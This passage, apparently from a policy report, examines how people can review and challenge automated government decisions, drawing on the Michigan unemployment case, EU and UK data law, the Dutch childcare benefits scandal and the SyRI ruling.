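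Bauserman and others sued the state. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages when the state takes their property without fair procedure, if no other adequate remedy exists. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan 2022). A judge issued the final order in January 2024, more than eight years after the computer stopped deciding cases. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money, an average of less than $7,000 each. The agency had separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million after its own review.

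A federal lawsuit against individual officials was less successful. The trial court refused to let the claimants sue as a group, which left only four of them. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave the last two supervisors immunity (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*), so they, unlike the state, did not have to pay. The four claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate.

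### Designing a better review

Some remedies have direct evidence behind them, while others are mostly common sense.

An official can record her own decision before seeing the software's result. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of an algorithm. Deciding first also keeps her judgement independent. People who analysed consultation responses without seeing the results of the Department for Transport's tool agreed with it much less than reviewers who had seen its results. But an official who decides first has to do the whole job herself, and people can cling to their first answer, as the West Point comparison suggests. A sensible compromise is to have officials decide first in a random tenth of cases, with a second official settling any disagreement between the first official and the software.

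Officials should give reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval when child protection staff override its algorithm. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice when staff are tired. In the emissions experiment, having to type a single number changed what people did. The evidence for requiring reasons in both cases is only indirect, and officials may paste in the same sentence every time. Asking them to name the fact in the file that supports the result makes that harder.

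The case for limiting caseloads is similar. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In their own experiment, people who took longer caught more errors but also overturned more correct answers, so extra time alone does not solve the problem. Officials still need enough time to read the files they check. If a file takes 20 minutes, an official can review 21 in a seven-hour day. Reviewing 10,000 cases a month would take about 24 officials, while reviewing only the 1,000 doubtful ones would take two or three.

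#### Measuring the reviewers

An agency can find out how well its reviewers catch errors by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport security does this by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent.

The agency also needs to plant correct results, and many more of them. If reviewers wrongly overturn 20 out of 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent. That range includes the break-even point of 2.1 percent from the earlier example, so even 1,000 test cases would not show whether the review did more good than harm.

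Test cases should include misapplied rules as well as typing errors, because people find misapplied rules much harder to spot. A test with only typing errors would have made the participants in the emissions experiment look excellent. The agency must remove the test cases before anyone acts on them.

Tracking how often officials override the software is easier, but the override rate doesn't show whether they were right to do so. The reviewers in the earlier example overrode 390 of 10,000 results, or 3.9 percent, and left 490 errors. Another team could override the same number, correct 380 errors and introduce ten, leaving 130. A rate close to zero suggests that officials are approving results without checking them, and a sudden change is worth investigating. To interpret the rate in other cases, the agency has to know how many overrides were right. It should also compare override rates for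 different groups of people, because of the pattern that Green reports among judges.

Agencies could try to choose sceptical reviewers, who did better in the experiment. Testing candidates on planted cases is fairer than asking for their opinions about AI, and it measures the skill the agency needs.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that authorities use in asylum, education, policing and welfare. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its results, and stopping it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU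 law has explicitly named a cognitive bias.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

Laux and Ruschemeier think this division doesn't fit the psychology of automation bias well. The provider has to make people aware of the bias, but many of its causes, such as workload and incentives, arise in the deployer's office. A warning on the screen would not have helped a Michigan official whose rules required her to find fraud when a claimant didn't reply. Awareness may not achieve much anyway. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

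The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what the official would have decided without it, and often nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could also call for planted test cases with known answers.

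These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as asylum and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Public bodies that buy a system before the duties apply can write their own conditions into the contract, including a trial with the officials who will use it.

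## Giving people a way to challenge decisions about them

An official who reviews a case carefully can still miss an error that the person concerned would notice at once. For example, the file may show that a woman has a job when she lost it in March. Contestability means she can dispute the decision and have it changed.

Suppose a city gives grants to tenants who are likely to fall behind with their rent. A statistical program estimates that risk from each applicant's income, rent, savings and household size, and refuses applicants whose risk seems low. It refuses one tenant because the city's records still include wages from her old job and so list her income as €1,900 a month instead of €1,300.

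### The steps of a challenge

To get the refusal changed, the tenant needs all of the following:

1. Notice: the city's letter tells her that a program made the decision and how she can object. The letter also has to reach her, so the city can't just post it to an online account that she may no longer use, as Michigan allegedly did.
2. Reasons: the letter names the facts that counted in her case, such as a recorded income of €1,900. "You did not meet our criteria" gives her nothing to dispute.
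3. Data: she can see the whole record that the program used, including anything the city got from other bodies.
4. Independent review: somebody who took no part in the refusal, and whose budget does not depend on it, considers her evidence and can change the result. Running the program again on the same record would only repeat the mistake.
5. Protection in the meantime: the city pays her provisionally or persuades her landlord to wait. Winning the appeal is worth much less to her if the landlord has already evicted her.
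6. A deadline: she has enough time to collect her papers, and the city has to decide by a fixed date. If it misses that date, it should pay her until it decides, so that it can't save money by being slow.
7. A remedy: the city pays the grant from the date she first qualified, covers losses such as late fees, and corrects her record so that the program does not refuse her again next month.
8. Correction of similar cases: the city finds out why the old wages were still on file and looks for other tenants with the same error.

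*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also calls for accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review, published timelines, and remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

Provisional payment is probably the hardest step to get a finance department to accept, because the city will pay some tenants who then lose their appeals. Protecting people during an appeal costs far less when an agency is demanding money from them, since the agency only has to collect later.

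### Why a true explanation may give no ground for appeal

People often treat explanation, recourse and contestation as the same thing, but they answer different questions:

- Explanation: why did the program refuse her? It gave most weight to her income and savings.
- Recourse: what could she change to get a grant next time? She could spend some of her savings.
- Contestation: why was the refusal wrong? The city counted wages that she no longer earns.

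*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which treats a decision as right, from contestation, which starts from the belief that it was wrong. If an agency makes a mistake and offers only recourse, the tenant therefore has to adapt to that mistake.

Explanations of automated decisions often take the form of counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. All of these could be true in the tenant's case:

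- She would have received the grant if her rent had been €150 higher.
- She would have received it if she had had another child.
- She would have received it if her income had been below €1,600.

She can spot the error from the statement about income, because she knows that she earns only €1,300. The other two statements are just as true, but they give her no reason to think that the city has made a mistake. If she took the statement about rent as advice, she would even look for a more expensive flat.

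Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Such errors tend to be random, so no procedure for choosing a counterfactual can guarantee that the applicant gets the one that exposes the error. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable. Huang and Grote also warn that an organisation with something to hide can choose the true explanation that reveals least.

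Comparing cases doesn't help the tenant much more. Suppose she learns that an applicant with the same income, savings and household, but €5 more rent, would have received a grant. If people this similar should get the same answer, the program is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be giving the other applicant a grant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even when a person's intuitions about fair treatment are right, several standard explanation methods can show only that the program errs somewhere close to her case.

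#### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an agency by its own standards. One is evidence that the agency used wrong data. If a city's program refused someone a grant but would have awarded it with the correct income, the city can defend the refusal only by doubting its own program.

The program may also fail to consider a relevant fact. For example, the tenant may have €5,000 in the bank that she holds for her disabled brother and cannot spend. The program has no field for this, so a person has to listen to her explain why it matters.

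The last is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and a different choice can change the result for one person without making the model less accurate overall. Suppose the city trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the tenant while 30 would give her the grant. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision her file supports, so a model that the city picked at random had at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging her file.

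That is a good reason to look at her case again, but not enough to decide it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. A city could run the 100 models before it sends any letters and give an official the cases on which they disagree. None of this applies to fixed-rule software, where the question is whether the city applied the right rule to the right facts.

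Counterfactuals are more useful for detecting discrimination. If changing only the tenant's nationality would have changed the result, she has a strong case even if nationality was not the main reason for the refusal. But a program may treat foreigners and women fairly in general and still disadvantage foreign women, so she would need to test combinations of characteristics. Three characteristics with two values each give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

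Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the program a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Unrestricted questions could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers cost money, but without them the questions will mostly benefit people who already know what to ask.

The two papers differ over how far an agency can be trusted to cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct answer, though they acknowledge this is often untrue. Huang and Grote treat the two sides as opponents. That seems the safer assumption for a benefits office with a savings target, which is why the reviewer needs to be independent.

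### The law in December 2026

In the EU, the tenant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data and, if software alone made the decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 generally forbids decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

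Article 22 does not expressly extend those rights to decisions authorised by law, which include most automated decisions by governments. It leaves the authorising law to provide "suitable measures". The GDPR's preamble lists a right to challenge the decision among the proper safeguards in every case, but a preamble only guides interpretation. The tenant can usually bring an ordinary administrative appeal, so how well she can challenge the decision depends heavily on national law.

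#### The court rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder for organizations to avoid Article 22 by adding a human step. Its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023) concerned a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors in her score, and said its clients made the decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it had not calculated it.

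The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The same reasoning should apply to a city whose officials almost always follow a program's score. But the judgment doesn't settle whether it applies if they follow the score in 70 percent of cases, and applicants rarely know how often officials do so. An agency that records how often its officials depart from the score could be required to disclose that figure.

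In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy, but the actual assessment was that she was not.

The court confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how the software reached the result. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must take the matter to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to the legal news service MLex (2025).

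The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision. Yet the judgment adds that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The city might therefore satisfy the court with a counterfactual, by telling the tenant about the extra €150 of rent. But the judgment also treats access to the data as a separate right under Article 15, and using that right would reveal her old wages.

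She should ask for the data in order to check it, because an organisation may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice ruled this in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

Article 22 still applies in its existing form, but it may change. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, but the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change in its first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their position on the wider GDPR reform in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that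 negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people for public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if an official made the final decision. But it doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed.

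The Digital Omnibus does not appear to delay Article 86, which is in Chapter IX of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, while the Act in general began to apply on 2 August 2026.

However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case is also postponed, so for now a person may have a right to an explanation even though nobody has to tell her that such a system was used.

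#### The UK's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22, but it requires organisations that automate significant decisions to inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions authorised by law, so on this point the British text gives people more protection than the EU's.

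The safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. When organisations judge whether someone was meaningfully involved, they must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act does not require the person who reconsiders a decision to be independent of the organisation.

The table shows how much depends on human review. In one version of the tenant's case, an official confirms the program's refusal after 20 seconds, while in the other he studies the file for ten minutes before agreeing with the program.

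| What the tenant wants | 20 seconds | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data (GDPR Article 15) | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of the program's logic (GDPR Article 15) | Probably | Doubtful |
| A right to contest (GDPR Article 22) | Only if the authorising law provides one | No, only an ordinary appeal |
| An explanation of the program's role (AI Act Article 86) | Yes, if the system already counts as high-risk | Yes, on the same condition |
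| A right to contest under the 2025 Act, if she lives in the UK | Probably | Probably not |

The official who spends ten minutes on the file sees the same outdated wages, so his refusal is just as wrong. The tenant needs to be able to challenge the refusal however long the official spent on it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents could object to decisions about their childcare benefits and go to court, but for years this failed to protect them. The state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. Over more than a decade, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than any mistake justified.

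From 2013, the office scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

After a check, the office applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and she pays €2,000. She can prove that she paid the provider all but €500 of the total. The office would have reclaimed the full €10,000, whereas reducing the benefit in proportion would have cost her about €420.

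Officials also harmed parents without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency, before establishing whether each family was entitled to them. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which ruled out a normal repayment plan. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families. That year an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice.

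#### How the appeals failed

Parents often received letters that did not state what was missing from their paperwork. Some who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. The office took far too long to rule on objections, and meanwhile often collected the disputed money by withholding other benefits.

The courts were independent and had the power to help. But the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the office's view that the law required full repayment, whether or not this was proportionate. A parent who had made a small mistake therefore lost her case even if the judge could see that the debt would ruin her.

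In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the office could reduce the benefit in proportion. Parliament had not changed the law, so the courts could have read it that way earlier. The Council acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Ludvig Beckman and his colleagues want appeal bodies to avoid machine learning. The Dutch courts did avoid it, but human judges can also apply a harsh rule mechanically.

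In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month.

#### What the model did and did not do

The model influenced whom the office checked, but the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they owed. If the office had chosen parents at random and kept the rule, it would still have ruined families, although fewer of them would have been foreign. Without the rule, the parent in the example would have owed €420, but the office would still have discriminated if it had kept using the model.

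The discrimination was almost impossible to challenge in an individual appeal. Parents did not know that a model had selected them, and a parent who had paid €500 too little would still owe it even if she proved that the tax authority had picked her because of her nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality was unlawful, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Parents needed somebody who could challenge the model itself on behalf of everyone it had scored.

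#### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's February notice *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average payment is €40,400, and the state has set aside €11.7 billion for the whole operation, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* reports. About 7,400 parents were still disputing their assessments in February.

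Parents who suffered further losses, such as a home or a job, can claim more. By March, about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received payment, according to the government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates each person's actual losses, and working through their claims would have taken another 15 years. The government asked them to switch to one of two faster schemes that pay standard amounts. A parent whose losses do not fit the standard amounts can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but the result may be lower.

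The faster schemes are also struggling. Palmen, the lawyer whose warning went unheeded, is now the minister responsible for compensation and wants every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation running one of the schemes handled about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675. At the current rate, it would handle about 4,500 claims in 15 months, instead of the roughly 10,000 required. According to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims.

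On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one affected mother, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, part of it rightly. It seized so much of her pay that a gross monthly salary of about €3,718 left her with €1,359, and she said she had twice lost her home because of the debts. The court found that the state had given too little attention to the children's interests, but it considered the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling.

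### What successful appeals reveal about errors

Agencies sometimes cite how few of their decisions are overturned as evidence that the decisions are accurate. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 800 (5 percent) appeal and 30 succeed, the agency can truthfully report that 99.7 percent of its refusals stood, although 8 percent were wrong and 770 people never got what they were owed.

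The success rate of appeals is no better as a measure of accuracy, because it depends on how many rightly refused people appeal. If 1 percent of the 9,200 people whom the agency rightly refused also appeal and lose, 30 of 132 appeals succeed, or 23 percent. If 4 percent of them appeal and lose, the rate falls to about 7 percent, even though the agency's decisions are the same.

On the same figures, getting more people to appeal could correct more cases than improving the reviewers. With perfect reviewers, all 40 of the wrongly refused people who appeal would win, ten more than now. If clearer letters and free advice raised the share who appeal from 5 to 20 percent, the agency would correct 120 cases even with its present reviewers.

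That still leaves 680 errors, so the agency also has to look for errors itself. Reviewers should record why they reversed each refusal. If 500 of the 800 errors came from the same outdated wage file, a single successful appeal could lead the agency to all 500. It could then rerun those cases with the correct wages and pay people without waiting for them to appeal.

To estimate how many errors remain, the agency needs to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If it rechecks 400 and finds 32 errors, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 11 percent. Rechecking 400 files would take one official about 19 working days at 20 minutes each. The official should contact the applicants as well as reread their files, since the tenant's file would still show the old wages.

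## Letting parliaments, courts and auditors challenge a whole system

An agency that rechecks a sample of its refusals may find outdated wage files, but it is unlikely to ask whether it should use the program at all. Appeals rarely address that question either, because each one concerns a single decision.

Suppose a city scores 100,000 households that receive a benefit and sends inspectors to those with the highest scores. The inspectors visit 8 percent of the 10,000 households in one poor district and 4 percent of the 90,000 elsewhere, although cheating is equally common in both. At the 4 percent rate, they would have visited 400 households in the district instead of 800, but nobody can say which households would have been left alone. A resident who was inspected and found honest has no decision to appeal against.

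She also lacks the evidence, because only someone who can compare visits across the whole city can see the pattern, and the city holds the list. The program may also be doing what the city wanted. If the city set it to find as much overpaid money as possible, it doesn't count a visit to an honest family as a harm. An appeal body can decide whether an inspector followed the rules, but it usually can't tell the city to give more weight to honest families.

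### Who should bring the challenge

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that individuals seldom succeed in challenging a system that affects a large group. They think bodies that represent the group are better placed to do so, provided those bodies can get the data the developers used. EU data protection law partly supports this approach by letting a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone asking them.

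Cavaliere and Romeo take up this argument and propose parliaments as the representative bodies, because parliaments traditionally hold governments to account. Parliament would get the source code, the reasons for choosing the program and a set procedure for disputing its results. It would mainly judge the program's effects, so members who cannot read code could still debate whether inspectors should visit one district twice as often as the others.

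Somebody has to measure those effects first, and the choice of measure can decide the debate. If the city reports only how much money the program recovers, the extra visits to the poor district may look like a success. Cavaliere and Romeo accept that governments have long had trouble measuring their own performance, with or without algorithms.

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) set out three conditions for collective challenges to AI companies: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and there must be sources of information that those in power don't control. These conditions suit governments too, but the existing ways to challenge a government's system meet them unevenly. The table shows the usual position, though national laws vary.

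| Instrument | Who can start it | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | The government | What agencies publish | Nothing |
| Audit office | Usually the office itself | Agencies' files and data | Nothing directly; it reports to parliament |
| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint, and often the ombudsman | Case files and internal documents | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |
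| Parliamentary inquiry | Usually a majority of members | Documents and witnesses it can summon | Nothing by itself, but parliament can change the law or the budget |
| Group litigation | People or organisations that the court accepts as claimants | What the parties disclose | The use of the system, if the court finds it unlawful |
| Standing citizen panel | Whoever the law that creates it names | What the agency or the panel's experts provide | Usually nothing |

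### What registers leave out

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

Government employees are the intended users of about 86 percent of the systems, but that figure doesn't show whom the systems affect. Border officers, for example, use a tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags.

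Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few systems have a completed impact assessment. Some systems don't need one, because Canada's directive requires assessments only for systems that help to make decisions about a person or business. But readers often cannot tell from an entry whether the directive applies.

The register has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa applications. The department has long said that Chinook contains no AI. A register limited to AI can therefore omit a tool that applicants and their lawyers want to examine. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they cannot say how well officers use any of these systems.

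#### A Dutch benefits tool

A Dutch city's register has an entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. To find out how useful the entry was, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, mapped the system using mainly the entry. They then asked two municipal officials, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations to add what was missing.

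According to the entry, the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry did not include the findings. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of violations in it. However, when asked on the form how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though it could hardly know that without counting them.

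Complaints about a benefit decision go to the caseworker who handled the case. If nobody collects them, 50 complaints about the same problem will look unrelated. An ombudsman who investigated one of them would learn from the assessment that the city had run "legal tests" on Avola, but not what the tests involved. The researchers describe these as possible failures and found no one whom the city had wrongly refused.

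One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Both were more interested in how the tool affected people than in how it worked. Rotterdam's audit office similarly concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform.

Registers are still useful because they make agencies find out what software they run and who is responsible for it, and they give auditors and journalists a list to start from. But to challenge a system, auditors and journalists need the documents behind the entry, which are slow to get through freedom of information requests. Publishing the assessments and error counts with each entry would help more than a longer description of the technology.

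#### Duties that nobody can enforce

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) suggests four questions to ask about any government policy on AI: whom does the AI affect, what harm does the government track, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to put things right? Registers mostly help answer the first two.

The researchers applied these questions to North Carolina's policies and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. The state requires its agencies to list their AI systems and to notify people the systems may affect. But the policy that requires notice by its own terms creates no enforceable rights, so if an agency fails to tell a benefits claimant about its software, she cannot use the policy to demand an explanation. She keeps her ordinary right to appeal, but has little reason to ask about software she has never heard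 of. A state plan from July 2026 recommends a channel for public feedback by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027, but the plan is only advisory.

Such protections can also disappear quickly. In 2024 a US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories of AI systems that agencies had been compiling since 2020. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that statutory rights take longer to create but last longer. They also warn that lists and plans may win the public's trust before anyone has a right to challenge the software, though they have not shown that this has happened.

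### How Dutch organisations stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020), the judgment that ended it, describes how it worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a joint project.
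2. They supplied data about people. The law allowed 17 categories, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits.
3. A foundation replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. Each warning sign added points, and less probable signs added more. One example was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles within a short time.
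4. If the points reached a threshold, the foundation restored the person's identity and passed the data to the ministry's inspectorate.
5. Analysts there chose whom to report to the participating bodies as worth investigating. The ministry could keep a report for two years.

The ministry announced each project in the official gazette, but it did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them. They could find out about a report only by asking.

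#### Who was allowed to sue

In March 2018 a coalition of organisations and two well-known authors sued the state, later joined by FNV, the country's largest trade union federation. The court rejected the two authors' claims because they could not show a concrete connection between their own lives and SyRI's data, which is hard to show when the system is secret. It also turned away the National Client Participation Council, a body created by law to represent benefit claimants, because the council had no legal personality and so could not sue.

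The case could proceed because Dutch law lets some organisations sue in the public interest. The court accepted as claimants the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, and an association of psychotherapy practices. This supports Edwards and Veale's argument, but it also shows why a law that creates an official body to represent claimants should give that body the right to sue.

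Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants. In a brief to the court, he warned that SyRI posed significant potential threats to human rights, especially those of the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

#### Why the state lost

The Hague District Court tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life to protect the country's economic wellbeing, but only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The court agreed with the state that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. It also rejected the claimants' argument that the state had to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective.

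The state lost because its safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion. The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself, but refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check this description. It also found it hard to see how someone could defend herself against a risk report without knowing how SyRI had produced it.

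Secrecy also made discrimination harder to rule out. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants argued that searching those districts would turn up more irregularities there, which would confirm their bad reputation. The court found a risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and no way to verify that the safeguards prevented this, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

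Projects also began without independent review. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, and no outsider assessed the combined files. The group that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect. It left in place the general power to share data to fight fraud and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves.

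The claimants won their case against SyRI without seeing its model. If a court treats a government's secrecy as a reason to rule against it, challengers can win even though the agency holds the evidence. But the judgment came six years after the law took effect, and the court did not establish whether SyRI had treated any particular person unfairly.

SyRI also shows the limits of prior authorisation. Parliament had passed a law that named the system and set conditions for using it. In 2014 the government's legal advisers at the Council of State warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the law did not cover.

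#### What came afterwards

The government did not appeal. SyRI's closest successor is an act on data sharing by partnerships of public bodies. The Senate passed the act, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", in June 2024, and it took effect in 2025. Its partnerships deal mainly with organised crime, financial crime and people with complex problems, so it is not a direct replacement for SyRI. The act forbids algorithms whose results people cannot follow and check. This formally answers the court's main objection, but outsiders can confirm that the ban is followed only if the partnerships disclose enough about their methods.

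### Reviews that do not depend on a lawsuit

Audit offices and ombudsmen can get documents that the SyRI claimants never saw. In 2022 the Dutch national audit office examined nine government algorithms, without any citizen having to prove that one of them had processed their data, and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. A change in the law had required the government to exercise discretion before cancelling a payment, but its software went on cancelling payments automatically. An individual appeal would probably have missed this fault, because a jobseeker who lost her benefits after missing an appointment could hardly have known that the software was out of date. The employment department had already paused such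 cancellations when the report appeared, so the Ombudsman was not solely responsible for stopping them, but the report made public the cause and the number of people affected.

Neither kind of office can usually order an agency to stop, so both depend on parliament, the press or a court to act on their findings. Parliamentary inquiries can make ministers testify in public, which is harder to ignore, but they tend to begin after the damage is done, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

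Some theorists would give citizens a permanent role. Aytac, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with binding powers over the algorithms of the largest social networks and search engines. Each board would handle only one issue, because several would overwhelm non-specialists. Adversarial hearings would make the boards less dependent on technical experts.

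Aytac argues, in part, that such boards would restrain companies without giving governments too much power. A similar board for government software could usefully consider how many honest families a city may disturb for each cheat it catches, a question no expert can settle. But it is less clear that the board should have the final say, because voters cannot dismiss people selected by lot for a bad choice, as they can a city council. It seems safer to let the board force the city council to debate the matter and give reasons, as East Belgium's citizens' council does for other policies.

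### What a parliament needs for a serious review

Parliament is normally the body that can change the law behind a system, no matter who investigates it. To judge a system properly, parliament needs five things from the agency.

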